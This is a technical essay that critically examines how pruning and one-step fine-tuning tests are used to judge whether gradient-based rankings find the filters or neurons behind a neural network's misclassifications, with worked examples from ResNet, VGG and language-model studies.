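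The comparison with the lowest-ranked filters is less demanding than it looks, because these filters hardly affect the loss on the image and removing them would not be expected to do much. Removing them still corrected some labels while leaving the average confidences unchanged, which suggests that some images in the set are so close to a tie that almost any disturbance will change their predicted labels. Which filters rank lowest also depends on a detail of the scoring. In the 2021 version, Levin and colleagues take the absolute value of the standardised score, so the filters with the most ordinary gradients rank lowest. The formula in the version published in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has no absolute value, so filters with unusually small gradients rank lowest.

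Levin and colleagues also interpret the same percentages differently in the two versions. In 2021, they called pruning "a blunt instrument" and reported that it often improves the model's behaviour on the misclassified image. In 2022, they concluded that the top-ranked filters are "indeed responsible for misclassification". The earlier wording is closer to what they measured, though even "often improves" overstates the result if it refers to the label.

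### Correct answers and random noise

Levin and colleagues also repeated the test on images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Switching off the top-ranked filters lowered the network's confidence in the right answer, just as it had lowered confidence in the wrong answer on misclassified images.

So pruning the top-ranked filters weakens wrong answers on misclassified images and right answers on correctly classified ones. The simplest explanation is that these filters tend to support whatever answer the network is giving. They may still contribute to the errors, but this result gives no particular reason to think that they are malfunctioning. Evidence of a malfunction would be that pruning them helps on misclassified images and does little harm on comparable images that the network classifies correctly.

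In the second experiment, they added small random numbers to the weights of the top-ranked filters instead of zeroing them, and found similar trends in all three measurements. They suggest this as another way to show that the filters are responsible for misclassification. It also partly addresses the concern about batch normalisation. A filter with slightly altered weights still responds to the image, so the results don't depend entirely on the constant that a zeroed filter leaves after batch normalisation.

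But the noise result is odd if adding noise removes a particular fault. For small enough changes, the effect on the loss is approximately $\sum_i n_i g_i$, where $n_i$ is the random number added to weight $i$ and $g_i$ is that weight's gradient. The random numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so this sum averages to zero, and small noise should worsen the error about as often as it reduces it. If the noise consistently weakens the wrong answer, it must be large enough for this approximation to fail, which suggests that it works by disrupting the filters.

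The size of the noise isn't quite clear. Levin and colleagues describe it as Gaussian with parameters 0 and 0.001. If 0.001 is the variance, as in the usual notation, a typical change to a weight is about 0.03, probably as large as many of the weights. If it is the standard deviation, a typical change is only 0.001, and a consistent effect would be harder to explain.

### The second ranking

Wang and Sato ran the pruning test with three sets of filters: those ranked highest by parameter saliency, those ranked highest by their peaks-over-threshold method, and random ones. They used the same network and the same misclassified ImageNet images as Levin and colleagues, but stopped at 50 filters. Pruning 50 filters from either ranking lowered wrong-class confidence by 25%, while pruning random filters lowered it only slightly. True-class confidence rose faster with the ranked filters than with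 the random ones. The correction rate for peaks over threshold reached 12%, the same as the best rate Levin and colleagues reported for parameter saliency.

If these figures and the earlier ones lie on the same curve, pruning the first 50 filters accounts for most of the fall in wrong-class confidence, and pruning the next 50 increases the fall only from 25% to 30%. The agreement helps check the original calculation, but it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for other networks or images, because both teams pruned one network on one set of images. Wang and Sato used fine-tuning to test the two rankings in their digit experiment, where the rankings later performed differently.

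They concluded from the pruning results that the two methods are almost equally good at finding the filters behind a mistake. Yet the methods pick filters from noticeably different layers of ResNet-50. Adding up the smaller of their two shares in each group of layers gives the most that their top-25 lists can have in common, which is 68% on average. At least 8 of the 25 filters must therefore differ on average. The real overlap could be far lower, since two lists can take the same number of filters from a group without choosing the same ones.

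Two lists that differ this much can't both be the exact set of filters responsible for the error, though they might share the few filters that matter most. Wang and Sato didn't test the shared filters separately. Doing so would take little compute. One could zero only the filters on both lists, then only those on one list, and compare the results for equal numbers of filters. If zeroing the shared filters produced nearly all of the effect, that would strengthen the case for both rankings. If zeroing the filters on only one list worked equally well, many different sets would seem able to produce the same result.

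### Pruning to find what a network needs

Pruning can also check a ranking of parameters without starting from a mistake. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez rank individual weights and biases by their gradients, averaged over many inputs and many slightly different values of the parameters. They then zero a growing share of the parameters and measure performance on a whole test set. A ranking of important parameters passes if performance falls faster than under random pruning. Levin and colleagues instead looked for an improvement on one image.

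Unlike the error tests, their experiments remove the same proportion of parameters from every layer except the last, which they leave intact. A ranking therefore can't beat random pruning just by selecting parameters from more sensitive layers, as parameter saliency might by favouring late ones. They also repeat each experiment ten times and report the spread. They found significant differences from random pruning with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) and similar trends with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

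Payne and colleagues also ranked parameters by their importance to a single CIFAR-10 class. Pruning the top-ranked ones reduced the network's F1 score for that class to zero, while its score over the whole dataset stayed at about 0.60. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that a network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The network needed the pruned parameters to recognise the class, so they weren't faulty. If the network had wrongly given that class's label to a picture from another class, pruning the same parameters would probably have weakened that mistake too.

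## What a pruning result can and cannot show

Suppose an analyst zeroes twenty filters for the shark photograph and confidence in "killer whale" falls from 0.60 to 0.30, while zeroing twenty random filters barely changes it. This supports the fairly narrow claim that, on this photograph and with every other weight unchanged, those twenty outputs together pushed the network towards the wrong answer. The filters needn't be defective to do that, and a few of them could account for the whole effect.

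A pruning result also includes how later layers respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct effects from total effects. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the answer when every other component's output stays at its original value. The total effect also includes the changes that the removal causes in later layers. A pruning test measures the total effect of setting a component's output to zero, which is one of several replacement values an analyst could choose.

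### The sign and size of the effect

The earlier estimate of how zeroing a filter changes the loss multiplies each weight $w_i$ by its gradient $g_i$, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

$$\Delta L\approx-\sum_i g_i w_i$$

A filter with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and gradients of 0.4 and 1.0 has an average gradient size of 0.7, the quantity from which parameter saliency starts. But the predicted change in loss from removing the filter is −(0.4 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 0.2) = 0, because zeroing the first weight lowers the loss by 0.2 and zeroing the second raises it by 0.2. A second filter with the same weights but gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 has an average gradient size of 0.1, and removing it should lower the loss by 0.07.

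Small training steps instead reduce the loss more through the first filter, even though its predicted contribution is zero. If each weight moves against its gradient by a tenth of the gradient's size, the loss falls by about 0.12 for the first filter and by 0.002 for the second. For components A and B in the earlier toy model, multiplying gradient by weight gives 3 and 1, which is exactly how much removing each component reduces the wrong answer's lead.

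The product is exact in the toy model only because that model is linear. Suppose a network has two classes and the wrong one leads by 4, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^4)$, or 4.02. If a component adds 3 to the lead, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the loss by 2.95, but the true fall is 2.71. If a component adds 6 and others subtract 2, the predicted fall is 5.89, which is impossible because the loss is only 4.02 and can't go below zero. The true fall is 3.89. Later layers add more nonlinearity, since a large change can turn a ReLU on or off. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to gradient-based measures of importance because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the current values.

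The formula also needs adjusting for batch normalisation, where zero weights leave a constant behind. For a filter that the analyst switches off completely, the calculation should use the normalised outputs $a_j$ and their replacements $a'_j$:

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

This version works for any replacement value. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, start from the same kind of estimate to look for the connections a language model needs for a task. They note that the estimate is often inaccurate in practice, and improve it by computing the gradient at several points between the original values and the replacements.

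Signs matter even more when an analyst removes many filters at once. If one filter adds 2 to the wrong class's lead and another subtracts 2, removing both may change nothing, even though each affected the lead. Parameter saliency ignores signs, so its top twenty filters can include both kinds. Before pruning, an analyst could compute a signed estimate of how removing each filter would change the wrong class's lead, which takes one more pass through the network. A filter with a large negative estimate may have contributed to the error, while one with a large positive estimate probably counteracted it.

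### What takes the place of the output

Switching off a filter also replaces its output with another value. Li and Janson divide the resulting damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about this particular input, and it is the only part of the damage that measures what the component was contributing. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or combine with the other components' outputs in a way that never occurred in training.

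One proposed way to reduce spoofing is to replace the output with an optimised constant, the fixed value that keeps the model's predictions closest to its usual ones on average over many inputs. Like zero, this constant carries no information about any particular input, so both replacements delete the same amount of information. Any extra damage from zeroing must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In each test sentence, two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They ablated whole blocks of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens). The table gives each method's damage for the median component as a multiple of the damage from the optimised constant.

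| Replacement | What takes the place of the output | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 |
| Resampled | The output on another sentence, chosen at random | 5.6 |
| Mean | The average output over many sentences | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | The output on the same sentence with different names | 1.1 |
| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage | 1.0 |

By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing its information. The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. Importance rankings based on the optimised constant had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those based on counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.59 for rankings based on zeroing.

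An analyst who uses an optimised constant to study a mistake has to optimise it over many photographs, because for a single photograph the constant that best preserves the prediction is the filter's actual output, which removes nothing. Li and Janson mostly compare predictions with the model's own. This makes an error test conservative, because the constant is chosen to preserve the network's usual behaviour, including its mistakes. An analyst who instead chose the constant to produce the correct labels would be training the network, and a corrected error would be a kind of fine-tuning result.

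Li and Janson were concerned with damage, but in an error test spoofing can also produce a false improvement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful way of seeing how. They compare a component's value on an input with its value on a matched input of the opposite class. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the second minus the first, any replacement value $v$ has a dose of

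$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the filter's original value in place, 0 removes the difference between the classes by setting the output to their midpoint, and −1 swaps in the other class's value. Suppose a filter outputs 2 on a photograph of a killer whale and 1 on a matching photograph of a shark, so the midpoint is 1.5. For the whale photograph, $\Delta$ is −1 and zeroing the filter is a dose of −3, which takes the output well past the shark photograph's value of 1. For the shark photograph, $\Delta$ is 1 and zeroing the filter is a dose of +3, which makes the output more typical of a shark than it was.

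Suppose the filter outputs 1.8 on a shark photograph that the network mistakes for a whale. Setting the output to 1.5 would remove the misleading signal, but setting it to zero would replace that signal with strong evidence for a shark, which might correct the label even if the filter had played only a small part in the error. For another filter, with outputs of −0.5 on one class and 0.5 on the other, zero is the midpoint, so setting the output to zero would remove the signal. Setting a filter to zero can therefore be a very different intervention from one filter to the next.

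How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the network. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in several models with zeros, with each neuron's mean, or with its "peak" value, the one it takes most often. In ViT, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zeros or means, and to 47.7% with peak values, a difference too small to be significant. Values taken from pictures of random pixels lowered it further, to 39.3%. In the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random or generated text.

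Most of the neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues studied have values centred near zero, which explains why setting them to zero worked nearly as well as setting them to their mean. Zero is probably also a common value for many ResNet filters, since a ReLU outputs zero wherever a filter's pattern is absent. It is less typical for the last filter in each block, whose output joins the residual connection before any ReLU. Zeroing a hundred filters together may also produce a combination of values that no photograph would, even if each zero is common on its own. So we shouldn't apply the nine-to-one figure from GPT-2 small to ResNet-50, or assume that zeroing is harmless there.

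Hanna and colleagues make this criticism of research that looks for a "language network" inside language models, similar to the brain regions that respond to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) selected the neurons whose values differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them harmed performance. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have values up to twenty times larger than others in their layer. A method that looks for large differences tends to select those neurons, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. The damage could therefore come from zeroing unusually large values, whether or not the neurons had anything to do with language.

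Researchers can answer this criticism by repeating the experiment with other replacements. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in four areas (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task. They used counterfactual replacements in their main experiments, which they repeated with means and zeros in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same area and on tasks in different areas.

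| Area the neurons came from | Counterfactual: same area / different | Mean: same / different | Zero: same / different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The drop in accuracy is at least two and a half times as large within the same area as in other areas in all twelve comparisons, so the use of zeros probably doesn't explain the pattern. The size of the drop, however, depends on the replacement value. For physical reasoning, the drop within the area ranges from 1.8 to 14.9 points. Zeroing does more harm than using the mean in two areas and less in the other two. Counterfactual values have the largest effect because they add evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence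 for the right one. A claim such as "these neurons account for 15 points of accuracy" therefore means little without the replacement value.

### Duplicates and compensation

A pruning test can also show no effect when the filters did matter. Suppose filters A and B are duplicates that both output 1 on the shark photograph, and the next layer computes A + ReLU(B − A), which equals the larger of the two. Removing only A leaves ReLU(1) = 1, and removing only B leaves 1 + ReLU(−1) = 1. The result falls to zero only when both are removed. Testing the filters one at a time would therefore show no effect for either, even if the whole mistake depended on them.

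Even when the effects of duplicates simply add up, removing one can still leave the label unchanged. Suppose each of two duplicates adds 3 to the wrong answer's lead and other filters subtract 2, for a total lead of 4. Removing either duplicate leaves a lead of 1 and the wrong label, while removing both gives the correct one. Confidence is more informative than the label here, since in a network with only these two classes, removing one duplicate would lower wrong-class confidence from 98% to 73%.

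Later components can also make up for a removal without being duplicates. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a person played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the score more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late layers of neurons normally lower the leading answer's score, and these lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the score that the answer had lost.

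This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect, and suggest that the model may be more likely to compensate for the removal of more important components.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the difference between the change in the right answer's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that for some heads the direct effect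 barely predicted the effect of ablation. Removing a head that directly raised the right answer's score sometimes raised that score further.

Part of the reason is layer normalisation, in which a language model divides its internal signal by a measure of the signal's overall size before producing an answer. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.1, and removing the head amplifies the remaining signal by 2%. The score first drops to 9.9, but the amplification raises it to about 10.1, higher than before. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It is especially likely when a head is zeroed. For one head they examined closely, zeroing shrank the signal on every token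 they measured, while substituting resampled values shrank it on 91% of tokens.

A vision transformer has this problem because it uses layer normalisation. ResNet-50 is unaffected when it runs with stored batch-normalisation statistics, because pruning then doesn't change the divisor.

Later components can also compensate in ways that make a pruning result ambiguous. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to an answer's score, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Pruning the early component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3, which is a fair measure of the early component's net contribution. Now suppose the later component is instead a dormant backup that adds 0.7 once the early one is pruned. The score again falls by 0.3, although the early component was contributing the full 1.0 in the intact model. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the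 later component was already active before pruning.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that cancelling is the usual explanation for small pruning effects. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed those neurons in steps and measured how 81 later neurons and combinations of neurons responded. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the change, and 52 of those opposed the original neurons from the start, whereas a backup should stay idle until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change also predicted the responses at sizes in between fairly well. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task, and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words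 about truth, so dormant backups may still be common elsewhere. Where the argument holds, small pruning effects are often correct measures of a component's net contribution, but not of what it does by itself.

Layers in language models often seem to oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's internal signal. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, and it reversed more when that contribution was larger. Compensation can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one attention head grew as the model was fine-tuned, so a component that was easy to detect by ablation before fine-tuning might be harder to detect afterwards.

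It's unclear how much of this applies to the filters of an image classifier. Patrawala and colleagues cite work on vision transformers in which layers tended to reinforce one another, the opposite of their own result. McGrath and colleagues cite older research on residual image classifiers that found layers often didn't depend on one another, which makes a later layer less likely to respond to a removal. Duplicate filters are a more likely problem, since Borkar and Karam suspected that many of their top-ranked filters were highly correlated. In either kind of network, a pruning test that finds no effect doesn't prove that the filters played no part. The result would be more persuasive if the analyst also removed the filters whose outputs correlate most strongly with the named ones and still found no effect.

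### When zeroing is too weak

Even without duplicates or compensation, zeroing a component may not change it enough to reveal its influence. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word by 768 values per layer. They ranked the neurons in the second layer by how much their average values differed between masculine and feminine Spanish words. When they zeroed the top 50, the model got 1% of words wrong, and none of those errors was a change of gender.

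They then left the same 50 neurons on and shifted their values towards the average for the other gender. The model got 49% of words wrong, and in 37% of cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing alone would have made the ranking look useless. In most of the languages and grammatical features they tested, about 400 of the 768 neurons in this layer could be set to zero without affecting the output. Zeroing 600 or 700 caused many errors, but mostly by making the model predict meaningless punctuation.

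However, the shift was a much stronger intervention. It was eight times the difference between the two averages for the highest-ranked neuron and decreased with rank to zero for the lowest. On the scale used by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, a shift of eight times the difference is a dose of −15, whereas swapping in the other gender's normal value is −1. Antverg and Belinkov tried multiples from 1 to 12 and report that low ones produced few of the intended errors. The neurons' ordinary values may therefore not have mattered much to the output, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information. The shift shows that large changes to these neurons can control gender, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons normally contribute to it.

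The ranking mattered for that kind of control. Shifting the lowest-ranked neurons never changed the output, and shifting random ones had little effect. With zeroing, good and bad rankings did not give clearly different results, and in some cases zeroing from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. This is a serious weakness in using zeroing to test whether a ranking has found relevant neurons.

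Between these extremes, an analyst working on the shark photograph can replace each named filter's output with its output on a similar photograph that the network classifies correctly. This keeps the values within the network's normal range while changing the signal that matters for the error. A suitable photograph is hard to find, however. Borkar and Karam had a clean copy of every blurred picture, but there is no copy of the shark photograph that differs only in whatever misled the network.

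### When the result is good evidence

A pruning result is evidence that the pruned units contribute to the errors if the effect grows with the strength of the intervention, exceeds the effect of matched controls, and persists when the units are set to a value other than zero. An effect that arises only because zero is an unusual value for those units could fairly easily show one of these patterns, but is unlikely to show all three.

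Han and colleagues come close to this standard. Besides changing the replacement value, they varied how many neurons they ablated in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15 points on other tasks in the same area and by 1 point on tasks in different areas. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43 and 17 points respectively, so the effect grew but became less specific. This is a good reason to report results for several set sizes, since the largest set has the largest effect but reveals the least about the named components.

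Levin and colleagues' result for wrong-class confidence meets part of the standard, because the drop in confidence grew with the number of filters and was much larger than the drop for random filters. But the random filters weren't matched by layer, and neither zeroing filters nor adding noise to their weights keeps their outputs close to the usual values. Repeating the test with the filters' outputs replaced by their means, or by their outputs on other photographs, would be easy and would remove much of the doubt.

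Turning the filters down gradually would also help. An analyst can multiply the normalised output of each named filter by 0.9, then 0.75, then 0.5, and so on to zero, recording the confidences at each step. The first steps barely change the output, so a fall in wrong-class confidence there can't easily come from unfamiliar values, and the signed estimate predicts how steep the fall should be. If confidence in "killer whale" declines steadily from the first step, the filters were very probably contributing to the mistake. If it holds until the last step and then collapses, the collapse is more likely to come from setting the outputs to zero.

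## The fine-tuning test, step by step

The fine-tuning test slightly changes the weights of the top-ranked filters, in the direction that should correct the mistake, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Levin and colleagues used it because pruning, which can only remove what a filter does, had proved too coarse.

### One step on one image

An analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Put batch normalisation in test mode and run the misclassified image through the network. Record the label and the confidences in the wrong and true classes.
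2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label, save it, and rank the filters.
3. Subtract 0.001 times its gradient from every weight in the top-ranked filters.
4. Run the image again and record the same things.
5. Run other misclassified images that resemble the first one but played no part in the update, and record the same things for them.
6. Restore the network and repeat steps 3 to 5 with other numbers of filters, then with random filters, the lowest-ranked filters and the whole network.
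7. Restore the network and move on to the next image.

Levin and colleagues tried 1, 5, 25, 75, 150 and 300 filters. They describe the upper limit as 1% of the network, though by their own count 300 filters is 1.2% of ResNet-50.

The step size of 0.001 comes from the last stage of ResNet-50's original training. At this step size, a weight with a gradient of 2 moves by 0.002. A single image influences the step much more in the test than it did in training, because the test uses the gradient from one photograph, while each training step used the average gradient of a whole batch of images.

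In test mode, batch normalisation uses its stored means and variances. In training mode, it would compute new ones from the one image in the batch, so the network's answer could change before any weight changed. It would also update the stored values in every layer, including layers with no named filters, and any correction could then come from those changes.

### An equal step for the comparison filters

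A small step changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i^2=-\eta\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of weights that the analyst updates and $\lVert g_S\rVert$ is the length of their gradient. Suppose that this length is 1 for the top-ranked filters and 0.2 for a random set. The loss then falls 25 times as much with the top-ranked filters. They gain a factor of five because their weights move five times as far, and another factor of five because each unit of movement does more good.

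Without rescaling, a ranking could win largely because its filters move further, and a bigger step might have helped the random filters as much. Levin and colleagues therefore rescaled the gradients of the random and lowest-ranked filters to the same magnitude as those of the top-ranked filters. In the example, this cuts the advantage from 25 to 5. The remaining factor of 5 still favours any set chosen for its large gradients, which limits what a win can prove.

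Their stated reason for rescaling, that the other filters' gradients are always smaller by the definition of the score, isn't quite right. A high standardised score means only that a filter's gradient is large for that filter, and a random filter from an early layer may well have a larger gradient. Rescaling would then shorten the random filter's step instead of lengthening it. Either way, the comparison is fairer because the two sets of weights move equally far.

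### Checking other images

Correcting the image used for the update is weak evidence that the chosen filters caused the error, because a small enough update to almost any set of filters lowers the loss on that image. Levin and colleagues treat this correction as a sanity check and give more weight to the effect on other images.

For each misclassified image, they found the ten misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles. A profile is the full list of an image's filter scores, and they measured similarity by the angle between two lists. In the first version of the experiment, the neighbours came from the ImageNet validation set, as did the images used for the updates. In the later version, the neighbours came from ImageNet-v2, a test set that other researchers collected separately. Finding the neighbours requires their true labels, because the scores depend on them, but the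 update doesn't use those labels.

If $g'_i$ is a weight's gradient on a neighbour, the update changes the neighbour's loss by about

$$\Delta L'\approx-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,g'_i$$

The products can be positive or negative, so the neighbour's loss may not fall. It falls only if reducing the loss on both images requires changes in broadly the same direction. Passing this check is therefore much harder than correcting the original image, and it suggests that the change is relevant to a type of mistake, not just to one photograph.

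There is some evidence that such neighbours share a type of mistake. Levin and colleagues looked at the neighbours of images in which the network mistook a beagle for a basset hound, or the reverse. Many of these neighbours were pictures taken from above or with the legs out of view, and leg length is a main difference between the breeds. When they searched by the network's internal features instead of by saliency, most of the neighbours were images the network had classified correctly.

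They also searched among 10,000 correctly classified and 10,000 misclassified images without restricting the results. Of a misclassified image's ten nearest neighbours, 10.8% were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified image. But gradients are larger on misclassified images throughout the network, so the scores would separate the two groups even if the mistakes had nothing else in common.

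A bigger problem is that the scores ignore signs, so the neighbours include mistakes in the opposite direction, as with the Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.3 and −0.2 on the image used for the update. The update lowers the loss on a neighbour with gradients of 0.2 and −0.1, because multiplying the two images' gradients for each weight and adding the products gives 0.08. It raises the loss by the same amount on a neighbour with gradients of −0.2 and 0.1, where the sum is −0.08.

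Averaging over all ten neighbours can therefore hide gains and losses that cancel. Reporting the two directions separately would be more informative. Levin and colleagues suggest that the shared filters matter for telling the two breeds apart but are badly tuned for it. If an update improved that tuning, both kinds of mistake should become rarer. If it only made the network more likely to answer "Great Pyrenees", one kind would become rarer and the other more common.

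The choice of neighbours also favours the top-ranked filters. Neighbours have similar profiles to the original image, so the filters that score highly on that image tend to score highly on its neighbours too. Changing those filters should therefore affect the neighbours more than changing random filters would. An analyst could avoid this by choosing neighbours without using the scores, for instance by taking other shark images that the network labels "killer whale".

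### Errors corrected

Levin and colleagues ran the test on more than 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had misclassified, starting from the original network each time. Updating the 150 top-ranked filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of the images as updating the whole network did. Updating the top-ranked filters also corrected more of the neighbours, and raised their true-class confidence more, than updating random or lowest-ranked filters did.

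The neighbour result is more important, but most neighbours stayed wrong, since the graph of corrected neighbours has a scale marked only up to 30%. Two updates can also correct equally many images while changing the confidences by very different amounts, so an update that matches the whole network on corrections may not have the same effect. Levin and colleagues also acknowledge that their updates introduced new errors, which can't be found by checking only the original image and its misclassified neighbours.

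They repeated the experiment on VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, using a step size of 0.0001 to match its lower learning rate in training. They kept the same filter counts, but VGG-19 has only 5,504 filters, so 300 make up 5.5% of the network. Success with 300 filters is therefore weaker evidence in VGG-19 than in ResNet-50 that the fix is confined to a small part of the network.

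Wang and Sato ran the one-step update on ResNet-50 with both rankings, parameter saliency and peaks over threshold. Updating 25 filters corrected about half of the misclassified images, and the two rankings did almost equally well. In both cases, confidence moved from the wrong class to the true one. They reported that their ranking also worked on VGG-19 and on a vision transformer. A transformer has no filters, so they scored the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, the numbers an attention layer uses to decide which parts of the picture to combine.

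Pruning had corrected at most 12% of the images. Fine-tuning uses the true label to compute the gradient, whose sign determines which way each weight moves, while pruning sets the same filters to zero whether that helps or not. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't mean that the ranking is better than the pruning test suggested.

### Why only one step

Ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps, but this test takes only one. Wang and Sato acknowledge that this may look odd and give two practical reasons. The first is that an update changes the gradients and therefore the ranking. The second is that peaks over threshold would then need new curves for every filter, fitted to gradients from the whole validation set. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so redoing this for each of 10,000 mistakes would take 500 million gradient computations before the second step.

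The other reason for using a single step is that varying the number of filters then takes little compute. Each weight can take only two values, the original $\theta_i$ and the updated $\theta_i-\eta g_i$, so the analyst can save the gradient once and switch filters between the two values. Going from 25 filters to 75 takes one more run of the network. With several steps, the second gradient would depend on which filters the first step had changed, so every filter count would need its own training run from the start.

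These are good reasons, but the result then depends heavily on the step size. If an update fails to correct an image, the filters may be the wrong ones or the step may have been too short. A step that is too long can overshoot, because the gradient is accurate only near the current weights. Both teams report one step size for each network. For VGG-19, Wang and Sato used 0.001, ten times the value that Levin and colleagues chose. If the gradient is saved, trying 0.0003 and 0.003 as well would take no more computation than trying two more filter counts.

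### Tuning the last layer group alone

After these results, Wang and Sato asked whether ImageNet was suitable for evaluating a ranking. They suspected that changing late filters would usually help more than changing early ones, whatever had caused the mistake. This fit earlier research by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer of ImageNet classifiers was enough to do well on tests where a misleading background or other irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right answer.

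They therefore tried a much simpler rule. For each misclassified image, they selected the filters with the largest gradients in the last layer group, conv5_x, and updated them by one step. This rule doesn't compare a filter with its own usual behaviour, and it excludes the 59% of filters in other groups. It beat both rankings by 5 to 10% on every measure.

This result casts doubt on reading success in the fine-tuning test as a sign of a correct diagnosis. Both rankings were supposed to find the filters behind each particular mistake, but a rule restricted in advance to one group of filters did better. That rule still used the image's own gradients to choose within the group, so the experiment doesn't show that information about the image is useless. It shows that neither standardising the gradients nor measuring their rarity was needed to do well on this test.

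Wang and Sato offer a plausible explanation. ImageNet is so large and varied that a network trained on it learns good general-purpose features, such as detectors for textures and shapes. Adjusting how the late layers use those features can then correct most mistakes. Some early filters may also need changing, but the test can't show whether a ranking includes them, because adjusting the late layers corrects the mistake anyway.

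### From handwritten digits to house numbers

They then looked for a case in which changing the late layers alone wouldn't be enough, and chose the ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and applied to photographed house numbers (SVHN). A network trained only on handwriting should need changes to its features. They trained it from scratch, because a pretrained network would already have had good features, and used SVHN's training images to estimate each filter's usual gradients.

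| Filters updated | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MNIST to SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter saliency | about half of errors corrected with 25 filters | wrong-class confidence falls by up to 2% |
| Peaks over threshold | about the same | wrong-class confidence falls by up to 6% |
| Large gradients, last group only | 5 to 10% better than either ranking | almost no change |

The methods ranked in the opposite order from ImageNet. The simple rule, which had done best there, now had almost no effect on any measure, while peaks over threshold, which spreads its choices over more layers, did best. Parameter saliency fell between the two, although 96% of its choices were also in the last group. On average, fewer than one of its top 20 filters per image was outside that group, so its small advantage over the simple rule may come from very few filters.

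Wang and Sato conclude that their ranking is better at discovering the filters that contribute to misclassification. The experiment favours it, but the effects are small. Lowering the confidence in a wrong digit by 6% is far from correcting half the errors, and no method came close to repairing the network in a single step. They describe subtracting the learning rate times the raw gradient and don't mention rescaling, so the ranking that chose more early filters may have done better partly because its weights moved further. Giving all three selections steps of equal length would show whether it did.

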